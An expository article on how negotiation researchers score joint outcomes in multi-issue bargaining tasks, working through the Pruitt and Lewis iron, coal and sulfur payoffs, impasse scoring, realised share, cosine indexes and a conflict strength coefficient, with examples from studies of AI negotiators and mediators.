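# Measuring joint gains in negotiation by adding the parties' payoffs, and when the total misleads

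## Negotiating over several issues and adding up the results

Integrative bargaining is negotiation in which the parties look for a deal that leaves both of them better off than splitting every difference down the middle. It is usually contrasted with distributive bargaining, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Walton and McKersie drew the distinction in 1965, writing about labour negotiations. *Increasing Integrative Negotiation in European Organizations Through Trustworthiness and Trust* describes distributive bargainers as dividing a fixed pie, and integrative bargainers as enlarging it by finding shared interests and trading concessions on matters they value differently.

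*Cogito, Ergo Contraho* (2025) repeats a well-known anecdote about two sisters who want the same orange. One needs the peel for baking and the other wants the juice. Cutting the orange in half gives each sister half of what she could use, while separating the peel from the juice gives each all of it. De Dreu (2014), in *Negotiating Deals*, defines negotiation as communication aimed at settling "perceived conflicts of interests", and the sisters' conflict was mostly perceived.

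Psychologists who study this kind of bargaining in the laboratory fix in advance a list of issues (price, delivery date, warranty and so on) and the possible settlements of each. They give each participant a table showing how many points or dollars every settlement would earn them. Participants normally see only their own table. The two then talk, and if they settle every issue, the experimenter can look up what the deal is worth to each of them.

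The experimenter then usually wants one number for how well the pair did. To test whether people bargain better in teams, for example, the experimenter can add the two parties' earnings. A concession that costs one side exactly what it brings the other then cancels out, leaving the part of the result that depended on both. The buyer's earnings alone would not be enough, since a buyer may earn more only because the seller gave in. *Team negotiation* (1996) compared teams with solo negotiators on this measure and found that joint profit was higher when at least one side was a team. *Moving outside the board room*, a 2023 experiment on negotiating while walking, used the pair's total points to measure overall performance and the difference between their scores to measure how evenly they had shared the points.

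### The iron, coal and sulfur task

In a 1975 experiment by Pruitt and Lewis, a buyer and a seller must agree on a price for each of three commodities. Each price has nine levels, lettered A to I. The buyer earns most at A and nothing at I, and the seller the reverse, so A is in effect the lowest price. *Conflict Strength* (Majer, Schweinsberg and colleagues, 2022) reprints the payoffs, which are in dollars.

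| Level | Buyer: iron | Buyer: coal | Buyer: sulfur | Seller: iron | Seller: coal | Seller: sulfur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1,750 | 700 | 1,050 | 100 | 250 | 150 |
| C | 1,500 | 600 | 900 | 200 | 500 | 300 |
| D | 1,250 | 500 | 750 | 300 | 750 | 450 |
| E | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 600 |
| F | 750 | 300 | 450 | 500 | 1,250 | 750 |
| G | 500 | 200 | 300 | 600 | 1,500 | 900 |
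| H | 250 | 100 | 150 | 700 | 1,750 | 1,050 |
| I | 0 | 0 | 0 | 800 | 2,000 | 1,200 |

Three issues with nine levels each allow 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 different deals. Three letters, in the order iron, coal, sulfur, identify each one. To value a deal x, each party adds up its own three entries, and the experimenter then adds the two results:

U_buyer(x) = b_iron(x_iron) + b_coal(x_coal) + b_sulfur(x_sulfur)

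U_seller(x) = s_iron(x_iron) + s_coal(x_coal) + s_sulfur(x_sulfur)

J(x) = U_buyer(x) + U_seller(x)

Here x_iron is the level the parties chose for iron, b_iron is the buyer's column for iron, s_iron is the seller's, and likewise for the other two commodities. A value summed issue by issue in this way is an additive utility. J is the joint outcome, also commonly called joint points or joint profit.

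The first two lines assume that what the buyer gains from cheap iron does not depend on the price of coal. For a real steelmaker it might, because cheap iron is worth less to a firm that cannot afford to fire its furnace. In the laboratory the assumption holds because the table alone determines what each participant earns. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to work out the table's entries first. Negotiation analysts encourage the parties to do this before they meet, and *Reducing Cognitive Effort in Scoring Negotiation Space Using the Fuzzy Clustering Model* calls the resulting set of numbers a "negotiation offer scoring system". The line for J assumes much more, because it adds one person's points to another's.

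One possible deal is a compromise that settles every issue at its middle level, (E, E, E). Another deal, (A, I, E), gives the buyer its best price on iron and the seller its best price on coal, and leaves sulfur at its middle level.

| Issue | (E, E, E): buyer + seller | (A, I, E): buyer + seller | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1,000 + 400 = 1,400 | 2,000 + 0 = 2,000 | +600 |
| Coal | 400 + 1,000 = 1,400 | 0 + 2,000 = 2,000 | +600 |
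| Sulfur | 600 + 600 = 1,200 | 600 + 600 = 1,200 | 0 |
| All three | 2,000 + 2,000 = 4,000 | 2,600 + 2,600 = 5,200 | +1,200 |

The buyer gains 1,000 on iron and loses 400 on coal, while the seller loses 400 on iron and gains 1,000 on coal. Sulfur contributes nothing, so each party comes out 600 ahead, for a joint gain of 1,200.

The same result follows one level at a time. Moving iron one level towards A brings the buyer 250 and costs the seller 100, so the total rises by 150. Moving coal one level towards I brings the seller 250 and costs the buyer 100, and again the total rises by 150. A move on sulfur shifts 150 from one party to the other. If i and c count how many levels iron and coal lie below A in the table, the joint outcome of any deal is therefore

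J = 4,000 − 150i + 150c

with no term for sulfur at all. It reaches its maximum, 5,200, when i = 0 and c = 8, whatever the parties do about sulfur.

The 1,200 is a joint gain, the amount by which a deal's joint outcome exceeds a stated baseline, here the compromise deal. The baseline has to be stated because the same deal has a joint gain of 5,200 over no agreement, if no agreement gives both parties zero. Published papers use the term loosely. *The Impact of Mixed Emotions on Creativity in Negotiation*, for instance, uses "joint gains" to mean the sum of the two negotiators' points, in a task where a pair could reach 16,100 without making any trade. A reader who mistakes such a sum for a gain over a baseline will badly overestimate what the pair achieved. The largest possible joint gain over the compromise deal, here 1,200, is the task's integrative potential, though researchers express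 it in more than one way.

### Kinds of issue, and the trade between them

Sulfur is a distributive issue because one party's gain equals the other's loss at every level, so the two entries always add up to 1,200. Iron and coal are integrative issues because the parties weight them differently. Iron is worth up to 2,000 to the buyer and 800 to the seller, and these values are reversed for coal. Despite the name, the parties disagree about iron as directly as they do about sulfur, and if iron were the only issue, no price would be better for both parties than any other.

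On a compatible issue both parties want the same result. The Pruitt and Lewis task has none, but Majer and colleagues also print a task by Murnighan and others (1999) in which a city planner and a development company negotiate over, among other things, retail space. Both earn 2,400 points at 12,000 square feet and nothing at zero. They could agree on 12,000 if they noticed that they both wanted it, and if they compromise on 6,000, each loses 1,200 points. Many tasks mix distributive, integrative and compatible issues. New Recruit, the simulated job offer that the walking experiment used, has eight issues, of which two are distributive, two compatible and four integrative. The engineering contract in *Group Facial Width-to-Height Ratio Predicts Intergroup Negotiation Outcomes* has one distributive issue, two integrative and one compatible.

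The exchange of iron for coal is an example of logrolling, which means giving way on an issue one values less in return for gains on one that matters more. The exchange can also be partial. If the parties start from (E, E, E) and move one level each on iron and coal, to (D, F, E), each earns 2,150. Every further pair of steps adds another 150 apiece until they reach (A, I, E). If they trade the wrong way, giving the seller its best price on iron and the buyer its best price on coal, they end at (I, A, E) with 1,400 each. Their total is then 1,200 lower than at (E, E, E), even though both have made a large concession.

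Logrolling also requires the parties to have two issues open at once. If they settle iron first, each step towards A is only a loss to the seller, who has no reason to grant it, so they naturally stop in the middle. The same then happens with coal. In support of this, Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations*, report that in experiments from 1976 and 1989, negotiators who had to make offers covering several issues outperformed those who had to take one issue at a time. Using a different design, the economists Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler similarly found, in *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, that beneficial agreements depended heavily on negotiations that allowed deals on bundles of issues.

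Differences in priority are only one source of such gains. Material accompanying one of Raiffa's books, available from the Harvard Program on Negotiation, uses the phrase "differences beget joint gains" for differences in the parties' estimates of probability, their willingness to take financial risks and the value they put on time.

### Dominated deals, Pareto optimality and walking away

The compromise deal in the iron and coal task is dominated, meaning that some other deal is better for at least one party and worse for neither. Both parties do better with (A, I, E), and also with the modest (D, F, E). A deal is Pareto optimal if no available deal dominates it. Every deal with the maximum joint outcome must be Pareto optimal, because any deal that dominated it would have a higher total, which is impossible.

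The reverse does not hold. Under (A, A, A), the buyer gets its best price on everything and earns 4,000, while the seller earns nothing. Any change would lower the buyer's payoff, so no deal dominates this one and it is Pareto optimal. Yet its joint outcome is 4,000, the same as that of the dominated compromise deal, so the total alone does not show which of the two is Pareto optimal.

Whether a seller would sign (A, A, A) depends on its reservation value, which is what a party gets without an agreement and so the least it should accept. If each party could earn 2,200 by dealing with somebody else, both should reject the compromise deal but prefer (A, I, E) to leaving. A pair that never discovered the trade would probably end without agreement, which is called an impasse. Experimenters do not often give participants such an outside option. Majer and colleagues found a quantified one in only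 2 of the 68 tasks they examined. Some experimenters instead set a fixed payoff for an impasse. In *People prefer to negotiate with women, even when outcomes are identical* (2026), where pairs divided camping supplies, each participant received five points after an impasse.

### Where the practice came from

Majer and colleagues count Siegel and Fouraker (1960), Kelley (1966) and Pruitt and Lewis (1975) among the early work behind multi-issue tasks. Psychologists of that period wanted to explain how people who cannot see each other's payoffs find a deal like (A, I, E). Walton and McKersie had proposed that the parties can either exchange accurate information about what they value or consider several issues at the same time. Kelley described negotiators who concede slowly on their low-priority issues and hold firm on the important ones. According to Yao and colleagues, Pruitt and Lewis observed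 a related pattern and named it heuristic trial and error. A negotiator tries out various packages that are equally good for himself, watches how the other side reacts, and lowers his demand only when he has exhausted the packages at that level.

The payoff table shows why this can work. Suppose the buyer holds out for exactly 2,600. Fourteen of the 729 deals give it that sum, so it has no reason to prefer one to another. The seller's payoffs from these deals differ widely, however. It gets 650 from (F, A, B) and 2,600 from (A, I, E). If the buyer keeps offering deals from this list and the seller turns down the poor ones, they can reach the highest possible total without either mentioning a priority. Pruitt reported in 1981 that some of his participants reached joint gains this way, with no insight into what the other side wanted.

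Raiffa's *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982), which devotes a whole part to two parties with many issues, introduced a different concern, how to advise a negotiator whose opponent may not be fully rational. Bazerman, Curhan and colleagues (2000), in *Negotiation*, call this a key turning point, and they fault the social psychology of the 1960s and 1970s for describing behaviour without clear standards of optimality. That criticism fits the iron and coal task poorly, though it may be fair as a judgement on hundreds of studies. The task has known payoffs, so anyone can see how far a pair fell short of the best total, 5,200. By 1990, the review *Negotiation behavior and outcomes* described objective, economic measures as the typical focus of research on negotiation performance.

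Multi-issue tasks are still common in negotiation research. Majer and colleagues searched eight management and psychology journals for the years 2006 to 2021 and found 290 empirical articles on negotiation, bargaining or conflict, of which 74, or 26%, used at least one such task. They cite a figure of 30% from an earlier review, *More than a phase* (Jang, Elfenbein and Bottom, 2018). The camping experiment of 2026 used a slightly refined version of this kind of task. Each pair divided three items of each of three supplies, and the computer randomly chose for each participant which supply was worth five points an item, which four and which three. Two people with identical priorities could earn at most 36 points together, while two people with opposite priorities could earn up to 42.

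## Scoring agreements and failures to agree

In the camping experiment, a computer assigned the value of each item to each participant. Experimenters usually assign payoffs this way because it gives them control. Every pair faces the same problem, and the experimenter knows the best possible total before the negotiation starts. If teams do better than individuals, it cannot be because their preferences happened to be more compatible. The drawback is that the participants' own preferences do not count. Someone who would never do without a warranty at home gives it up in the laboratory for a few hundred points, so the experiment measures how well people pursue goals assigned to them.

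The alternative is to ask people what they want. For example, in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had the sellers in a dispute over a basketball jersey divide 100 points among the issues before they began. Stated payoffs come closer to people's own priorities, but each pair then has a different best total, and any error in the answers carries over into the scores. When Hale and Gratch asked again after the dispute, the new answers correlated with the old ones at only .58 on average. The dispute may have changed people's minds, or their first answers may have been rough guesses. Paying people for getting what they said they wanted does not fully solve this, because a seller who expects to lose on the refund can earn more by putting her points on something else.

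### From levels to numbers

To score a deal, somebody must decide how much weight each issue gets and what the outcomes between the best and the worst on each issue are worth. In the jersey dispute, a full refund counted as 1 for the buyer, a partial refund as 0.5 and no refund as 0. This scoring assumes that the buyer's satisfaction rises in equal steps from no refund to a partial refund to a full one.

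The iron and coal task assumes the same straight line, since each step on iron lowers the buyer's payoff by 250. Suppose instead that the buyer mostly fears the highest prices, so that each step from A to E lowers its payoff by 100 and each step from E to I lowers it by 400. Iron is still worth 2,000 to the buyer at A and nothing at I, but the middle price, E, is now worth 1,600 instead of 1,000. The compromise total rises from 4,000 to 4,600 while the best total stays at 5,200, so the integrative potential halves even though the buyer gives iron as much weight as before.

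Scoring an outcome is only a task design choice when payoffs are assigned to participants, but when participants state their own payoffs, it requires guessing what each of them thinks. A wrong guess changes which deals look efficient.

### Points from zero, or surplus

The joint outcome J counts each party's points from zero. The other common choice is to count only what each party gains over its reservation value. If r_buyer and r_seller are the two reservation values, the total surplus of a deal x is

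P(x) = (U_buyer(x) − r_buyer) + (U_seller(x) − r_seller) = J(x) − (r_buyer + r_seller)

Suppose each party in the iron and coal task could earn 1,500 elsewhere. Subtracting their combined 3,000 from every deal leaves the compromise deal with a surplus of 1,000 and the best deal with a surplus of 2,200. The gap is still 1,200, but the compromise deal looks much worse as a percentage, because its 4,000 points are 77% of the best total while its surplus is 45% of the best surplus. A percentage of the maximum therefore means little unless the reader knows which total was counted as zero.

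Surplus matters most when reservation values differ from pair to pair. Two people who sign a deal worth a combined 5,000 have gained only 200 if each could have had 2,400 elsewhere. Two others who sign a deal worth 4,400 have gained 1,400 if their alternatives were worth 1,500 each.

The sum can still hide a bad decision by one party. With reservation values of 1,500, the deal (A, A, A) gives the buyer a surplus of 2,500 and the seller a surplus of −1,500. The total is 1,000, although the seller should have walked away. Anyone who reports total surplus therefore has to check each party's surplus as well.

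*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses surplus to score AI language models on exercises adapted from MBA negotiation courses. Two negotiators exchange messages for up to six rounds. Each knows only its own payoffs and its own best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA), whose value is its reservation value. The researchers divide a deal's total surplus by the largest surplus the scenario allows.

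To measure joint success, researchers had each of 13 models from 2025 negotiate a job offer against a copy of itself 20 times. Twenty-three pairs of business students averaged 0.874 of the maximum on the same exercise. Three models did significantly better, led by OpenAI's GPT-5 with 0.960, and six did significantly worse, down to 0.754 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers then added private steps before each message. One step summarised the offers so far and inferred the other side's priorities, and another planned the next move. With these steps, no model was significantly worse than the students, and five were better.

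Zhu and colleagues also had different models negotiate with each other and ranked them by the share of the surplus each one took. GPT-5 came first with and without the added steps. In a separate exercise, GPT-5 negotiated the price of a property with students and took 60.3% of the surplus on average. These shares do not measure joint success, and in the property exercise they could not have, because the surplus was $200,000 at any agreed price. In a job negotiation with several issues, the students took 53.8%, which was not significantly different from half.

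The researchers separately counted how often a model accepted a deal worse for it than walking away. Most models never or hardly ever did, but ERNIE-4.5, without the added steps, did so in about 5% of its agreements with other models.

### What to do with an impasse

A pair that fails to agree has no deal in the payoff table, so the experimenter must decide what score to give it, if any. This decision can reverse a result. Suppose ten pairs negotiate in each of two conditions, and every party has a reservation value of 1,500. In condition 1, six pairs reach deals worth 5,000 and four pairs fail. In condition 2, all ten pairs reach deals worth 4,400.

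| Treatment of an impasse | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | 30,000 / 6 = 5,000 | 44,000 / 10 = 4,400 |
| Score it as zero | 30,000 / 10 = 3,000 | 44,000 / 10 = 4,400 |
| Score it at the reservation values | (30,000 + 4 × 3,000) / 10 = 4,200 | 44,000 / 10 = 4,400 |

Dropping the pairs that failed to agree is right for measuring how good the deals were when pairs reached one. It is a poor basis for saying that condition 1 makes people better at finding trades, because the six remaining pairs may have had the easier conversations. In condition 2, four pairs like the ones dropped may have struggled through to mediocre deals and lowered that condition's average.

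If failures to agree score zero, the average is the value that agreements produced per negotiating pair. That would suit an organisation judging what its negotiators bring in, but it treats parties who failed to agree as if they had nothing. Scoring failures at the parties' reservation values measures how well off the parties ended up, whether through this deal or through their alternatives, so the result depends on how good those alternatives were. The two conditions would tie if each reservation value were 1,750, and condition 1 would have the higher average if the values were above that.

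Zero also means something different when the experimenter counts surplus. A pair that walks away has zero surplus by definition, so the averages become 1,200 and 1,400, each 3,000 less than in the last row of the table. "We coded impasses as zero" can therefore describe either of two rules. In this example, the gap between the conditions is 200 if zero refers to surplus and 1,400 under the other rule.

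Experimenters should report the impasse rate with the average, whichever scoring rule they pick. An average of 4,200 could come from six good deals and four failures, or from ten pairs who all agreed but made poor trades. The first group needs help reaching agreement, and the second needs help finding better trades.

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, analysed their results with and without the negotiations that ended in no deal, and the finding changed. They recruited 253 people to write instructions for AI agents, which then met each other in about 120,000 negotiations. A language model rated each set of instructions for warmth. Across all the negotiations over several issues, warmer agents created significantly more value with their counterparts. Among the negotiations that ended in a deal, this effect was no longer significant, and the warm agents earned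 fewer points for themselves. The results differ because warm agents reached agreement more often. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that warmer agents make better trades, though a reader who saw only the first result might think so.

*PieArena* has a similar problem that is easier to miss. Its formal definitions give a failed negotiation a surplus of zero, but its averages for models negotiating with their own copies include only agreed deals. With the added steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rose from 0.754 to 0.860, but the number of deals it reached in 20 attempts fell from 20 to 12. If the eight failures count as zero, its average with the added steps is 0.860 × 12 / 20 = 0.516, far below 0.754. The same calculation turns Grok-3's gain into a loss, from 0.811 to 0.722, and eliminates GPT-4.1's gain. The other three models with significant gains still improve.

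Some of these failures may not have been ordinary impasses, because Zhu and colleagues counted an agreement only if both sides wrote down identical terms and respected the scenario's constraints. Two agents that thought they had a deal could still fail this check. A score of zero may then be too harsh for their bargaining, though a firm that relied on them would still have no contract.

### How researchers have handled impasses

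In *Negotiation Impasses*, Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022) examined 1,015 studies and found no standard way of handling impasses. In 585 of the studies, the results did not mention them. Another 98 excluded the pairs that failed to agree, and 61 gave those pairs a substitute score, most often the reservation value (19 studies) or zero (16). A few used the lowest score that any pair had obtained.

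In one count, cited in a later paper, 15 of 34 studies had given an impasse the midpoint value. This is hard to defend, because in the iron and coal task it would give 4,000 points to a pair that failed to agree, as many as to a pair that compromised on every issue.

Schweinsberg and colleagues recommend that researchers report four things:

- the number of agreements and impasses in each condition
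- a test of whether the condition predicts impasse, if the theory has anything to say about it
- the average and spread for agreements alone
- the same figures with impasses included at the reservation values, provided the instructions stated them

They advise against substituting any number where the instructions gave no such values. The last recommendation follows a rule that Tripp and Sondak (1992) had already proposed in *An evaluation of dependent variables in experimental negotiation studies*. Only 19 of the 1,015 studies applied that rule.

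This advice is sound, but few tasks put a number on the outside option, so researchers often can't calculate the last set of figures. They can partly solve this problem when participants know in advance what they will receive if they fail to agree. The five points in the camping experiment were effectively a reservation value. Likewise, if participants know that they will earn nothing without a deal, zero is the correct value rather than a penalty the researcher has added.

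### Why pairs fail, and when they should

Scoring every impasse as a failure assumes that nobody wanted it. Schweinsberg and colleagues call an impasse wanted if both parties see a benefit for themselves, forced if only one does, and unwanted if neither does. In their survey about people's most recent failed negotiation, 17% of the impasses were wanted, 39% forced and 44% unwanted.

The review sorts the causes of impasse into features of the situation, behaviour between the parties, and errors of judgement. The first group includes good alternatives and poor channels of communication. In one experiment it cites, 46% of negotiations failed when each offer arrived after a 45-second delay, compared with 14% when offers arrived immediately. Anger and extreme first offers can provoke the other side into leaving. People also tend to think whatever favours them is fair, which can make a reasonable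 offer seem insulting. The review links these causes to the three types of impasse, but much of that is inference, because an experiment that records only whether a pair agreed cannot show who wanted to leave.

The finding about teams is the most awkward for scoring. According to the review, teams earn higher joint profits than individuals but also reach more impasses, the same pattern as in condition 1. A researcher who leaves out the impasses will see only the higher profits.

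Laboratory tasks often hide the problem of scoring impasses by making them rare. Schweinsberg and colleagues describe a comparison of American and Taiwanese negotiators. In the first study, 29% of the pairs failed to agree, 15 of them Taiwanese and 2 American. For the second study, the researchers added a statement that the goal was to reach an agreement worth as many points as possible, with a minimum of 100, and a few questions after the negotiation. The impasse rate fell to 1.15%. Impasses are common outside the laboratory. Their review cites an analysis of 25 million eBay negotiations, 55% of which ended without a deal.

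Pressure to agree does the most damage when no deal beats both parties' reservation values. If the buyer and the seller of iron and coal could each earn 2,700 elsewhere, they would have 5,400 in total without a deal. The best deal, (A, I, E), is worth 5,200, so walking away is the right result. Scoring impasses as zero would rank a pair that signed this deal 5,200 points above a pair that correctly left, and dropping impasses would remove the correct pairs from the data. Only scoring impasses at the reservation values ranks the pair that left higher, with 5,400 against 5,200.

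Zhu and colleagues used a case of this kind to screen models before the main tests. The buyer of a site insists on complete freedom to use it, and the seller will sell only if the present use continues. Their price limits overlap, but no price can make up for giving up either demand, so the researchers assigned a utility of minus infinity to any deal that violated one. Of 232 models, 149 walked away in all six attempts, and the other 83 made a deal at least once.

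## Comparing the total with what the task allowed

Even when every pair reaches agreement, a raw total means little unless the reader knows which totals the task allowed. In the camping experiment, 36 points is the highest possible total for two people with identical priorities. Two people with opposite priorities could score more, but they could also reach 36 without noticing that their priorities differed.

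Comparisons between conditions can mislead in the same way. *On Solving Puzzles with Numerous Pieces* (Warsitzka, 2020) describes an experiment by Geiger and Hüffmeier in which some pairs negotiated four issues and others eight. The eight-issue pairs earned more, but more was available to them. When the researchers extrapolated the four-issue results to the larger scale, they found that the eight-issue pairs had done worse.

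### Three scores for one deal

In the iron and coal task, totals run from 2,800 to 5,200, and the compromise deal is worth 4,000. Suppose a pair settles on (B, H, E), which is one step short of the full trade on both iron and coal. Each party earns 2,450, for a total of 4,900. An experimenter could report this result in three ways:

- as a percentage of the maximum, 4,900 / 5,200 = 94%
- as a percentage of the integrative potential, (4,900 − 4,000) / (5,200 − 4,000) = 75%
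- as a percentage of the range, (4,900 − 2,800) / (5,200 − 2,800) = 87.5%

The percentage of the integrative potential is the realised share. For any deal x it is

R(x) = (J(x) − J(compromise)) / (J(best) − J(compromise))

| Deal | Total | Percentage of maximum | Realised share | Percentage of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, I, E), the full trade | 5,200 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| (B, H, E) | 4,900 | 94% | 75% | 87.5% |
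| (E, E, E), the compromise | 4,000 | 77% | 0% | 50% |
| (I, A, E), the wrong trade | 2,800 | 54% | −100% | 0% |

The percentage of the maximum makes every pair's result look better than it is. No agreement in this task can score below 54%, and a pair that found no trade gets 77%. The percentage also depends on which total counts as zero. The other two scores don't, because they subtract one total from another, so any fixed amount added to every deal cancels out.

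The realised share is usually the most informative of the three, since it measures how much a pair gained from looking beyond the middle of each issue. It can mislead when the potential gain is small. A pair that could have gained only 2 points over the compromise but ended up 4 below it has a realised share of −200%. Averaging this with the 80% of a pair that captured 40 of a possible 50 points gives −60%, which describes neither pair. Where potentials differ, it is safer to divide the total gain by the total potential. Together, the two pairs captured 36 of 52 points, or 69%.

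When payoffs rise in equal steps, the percentage of the range adds no information, because it is always halfway between the realised share and 100%, as 87.5 is halfway between 75 and 100. With unequal steps, this relation does not always hold. For the buyer who mostly fears the highest iron prices, the compromise deal is worth 4,600, which is already 75% of the range, so a pair could look successful on this score without having made any trade.

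The range is still useful when the compromise deal is unclear. For instance, an issue with six options has no middle one, though Majer and colleagues suggest using a value halfway between the third and the fourth. Another possible baseline is the average of all available deals, which is also 4,000 in the iron and coal task.

*Measures of Joint Performance in Dyadic Mixed-Motive Negotiations* (Clyman, 1995) showed that every measure of joint performance favours particular divisions of the payoffs in at least some settings. In the iron and coal task, a pair reaches a realised share of 100% only if each party earns between 2,000 and 3,200. A buyer strong enough to hold out for 3,600 could sign (A, E, A), leaving the seller with 1,000. The pair's realised share would then be 50%, even though no other deal dominates this one.

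### How much the parties' priorities allow

An experimenter can find the highest total one issue at a time, without checking all 729 deals. Each party's payoff is a sum over issues, so the highest total for a deal is the sum of the highest totals on the separate issues. For opposed issues with equal steps, an even shorter method uses only the parties' weights.

Suppose each party has 100 points to spread over the issues. Let a_k be the buyer's weight on issue k and b_k the seller's, and let t be how far the settlement lies towards the buyer's best level, from 0 to 1. The buyer earns t × a_k and the seller earns (1 − t) × b_k. Together they earn

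t × a_k + (1 − t) × b_k = b_k + t × (a_k − b_k)

If the buyer cares more about the issue, this sum keeps growing until t = 1, where it equals a_k. If the seller cares more, it is highest at t = 0, where it equals b_k. Either way, the best total on the issue is the larger of the two weights. The middle level gives the average of the weights, and the larger of two numbers exceeds their average by half the difference between them. Adding up the issues gives

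highest total = Σ max(a_k, b_k)

integrative potential = ½ × Σ |a_k − b_k|

The compromise deal totals 100 points because each party gets half of its 100. The potential is zero when the parties weight the issues identically and 100 when they care about entirely different issues.

In the iron and coal task, the buyer's payoffs correspond to weights of 50, 20 and 30, and the seller's to 20, 50 and 30. The differences are 30, 30 and 0, so the potential is 30 points. Each party can earn up to 4,000 dollars, so a point is worth 40 dollars and the potential is the familiar 1,200 dollars.

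The shortcut fails if payoffs do not move in equal steps. In *From Overload to Convergence*, Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had people negotiate a property rental with an AI landlord. One issue, which utilities the rent included, had seven options with joint payoffs of 100, 100, 110, 120, 130, 135 and 130. Someone who looked only at the two ends would put the highest total at 130, when the sixth option yields 135. They would also put the compromise at 115, halfway between the ends, when the middle option is worth 120. The two errors cancel here, so the potential is 15 either way, but they won't always. Adding the two payoffs at every level avoids the problem, and for iron, coal and sulfur it takes only 27 additions.

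### Why cosine similarity is a poor substitute

Hale and Gratch measured integrative potential differently in their study of disputes over a basketball jersey. They took one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists of weights:

index = 1 − Σ (a_k × b_k) / (√Σ a_k² × √Σ b_k²)

Cosine similarity treats two lists of numbers as arrows and measures the angle between them. Identical priorities give an index of 0, and priorities with no overlap give 1. The index agrees with the formula based on points at these two extremes but can differ a good deal in between.

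| Buyer's weights | Seller's weights | Extra points available | Cosine index |
|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 50, 0) | (50, 0, 50) | 50 | 0.50 |
| (25, 25, 25, 25) | (65, 35, 0, 0) | 50 | 0.32 |
| (55, 45, 0) | (55, 0, 45) | 45 | 0.40 |

Two of these pairs could gain 50 points over the compromise deal, yet their indexes are 0.50 and 0.32. The pair that could gain only 45 has a higher index than one of them. This happens because the cosine calculation squares the weights, so the index depends on how far each party concentrates its points on a few issues, as well as on how much the parties differ. The index is a reasonable rough measure of dissimilar priorities, but it does not measure how many points a trade can bring. Dividing a pair's gain by it therefore does not give the share of the possible gain that the pair realised.

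The points formula and the cosine index both give the wrong answer on a compatible issue, because a list of weights does not show which result each party wants. If both parties put all 100 points on one issue, both formulas give zero. That is correct if the parties want opposite results, but if they want the same result, the compromise deal is worth 100 and the best deal 200, so the potential is 100.

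The points formula is easy to repair. On a compatible issue, the best level gives both parties their full weight and the middle level gives both half, so the experimenter replaces the difference |a_k − b_k| with the sum a_k + b_k. Entering the seller's weight as a negative number has the same effect. But using a negative weight in the cosine index gives 2 for the pair that wants the same result, which is outside the 0 to 1 scale that Hale and Gratch describe.

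### The conflict strength coefficient

Majer and colleagues wanted a single number that would let researchers compare the incentives in different tasks. Their conflict strength coefficient compares what one party can gain by cooperating with what it can gain by winning everything, with both gains measured from the compromise deal:

conflict strength = 1 − (joint optimum − compromise) / (individual optimum − compromise)

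All three values are one party's own payoff. In the iron and coal task, a party earns 2,000 from the compromise deal, 2,600 from the full trade with sulfur split evenly, and 4,000 if it gets its best price on everything. The coefficient is 1 − 600 / 2,000 = 0.70.

When each party has 100 points and payoffs rise in equal steps, the coefficient is one minus the integrative potential divided by 100, so a potential of 30 points gives 0.70. The coefficient restates the potential so that a higher number means more conflict. Majer and colleagues restrict it to two-party tasks where both sides have equivalent payoff structures.

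Their explanation of the number does not match the formula. They write that a coefficient of 0.65 means the competitive incentives are "65% larger than the cooperative incentives". In their example, a version of the city planning task, the competitive incentive is 4,600 and the cooperative one is 1,600, so the competitive incentive is about 188% larger. The coefficient actually means that the cooperative incentive is 65% smaller than the competitive one.

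| Task | Cooperative incentive | Competitive incentive | Coefficient | Competitive ÷ cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City planning, primarily integrative | 3,300 | 4,600 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| City planning, primarily distributive | 1,600 | 4,600 | 0.65 | 2.9 |
| Iron, coal and sulfur | 600 | 2,000 | 0.70 | 3.3 |

The error grows with the coefficient. At 1.00 there is no cooperative incentive, so a percentage can't express how much larger the competitive incentive is. The coefficients and the ranking of tasks by them are correct.

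A more serious limitation is that the coefficient does not separate gains made by trading from gains made by noticing a shared interest. Majer and colleagues measure compatible issues from the middle level too, because the parties start out unaware of each other's payoffs. In the primarily distributive city planning task, the planner and the developer can together gain 3,200 points over the compromise deal. Of these, 3,000 come from retail space and the choice of inspector, where both want the same result, and only 200 come from trading. The task's coefficient of 0.65 is close to the 0.70 of the iron and coal task, where all the potential gain comes from trading. A course that taught people to ask about priorities and swap concessions could work well in the iron and coal task but have almost nothing to improve in the city planning task.

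Across the 68 tasks that Majer and colleagues examined, the coefficient ranged from 0.42 to 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The mean was 0.70, the same as for the iron and coal task. In a typical task, a pair that splits every difference already has 100 points out of a possible 130, on the scale where each party has 100. None of the 68 tasks was strongly cooperative; even the lowest coefficient was well above the 0.28 of the primarily integrative city planning task. The three tasks used in research on gender all had coefficients between 0.61 and 0.64, so those studies' findings about men and women might not hold for tasks with much more or much less to gain from trading.

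The researchers also found that, across the tasks for which they had results, a higher coefficient went with a lower realised share (r = −0.42, p = 0.016). They took this as preliminary evidence that the coefficient is valid. It is also a reason for caution about the realised share, which evidently depends on the task as well as on the negotiators. The reason for the correlation is unclear. People may bargain harder when winning everything is worth much more than cooperating, or the tasks with low coefficients may include more compatible issues, which are easier to settle well.

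### Mediators in the jersey dispute

Hale and Gratch's study shows why an experimenter might want to know each pair's potential. They recruited 164 people to play a seller accused of sending the wrong basketball jersey. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, played the angry customer. Some disputes had no mediator, some had a human mediator, and the rest had an AI mediator, for which a smaller model decided when to step in and GPT-5 wrote the messages. The researchers hired novices online as the human mediators. Both kinds of mediator could see what each side cared about, and the human mediators earned a larger bonus if the parties realised more of the potential.

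The buyer's weights were the same in every dispute, while each seller chose her own.

| Issue | Buyer | Average seller | Larger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 57 | 38.9 | 57 |
| Buyer's review of the seller | 14 | 30.3 | 30.3 |
| Seller's review of the buyer | 16 | 15.7 | 16 |
| Apology | 13 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
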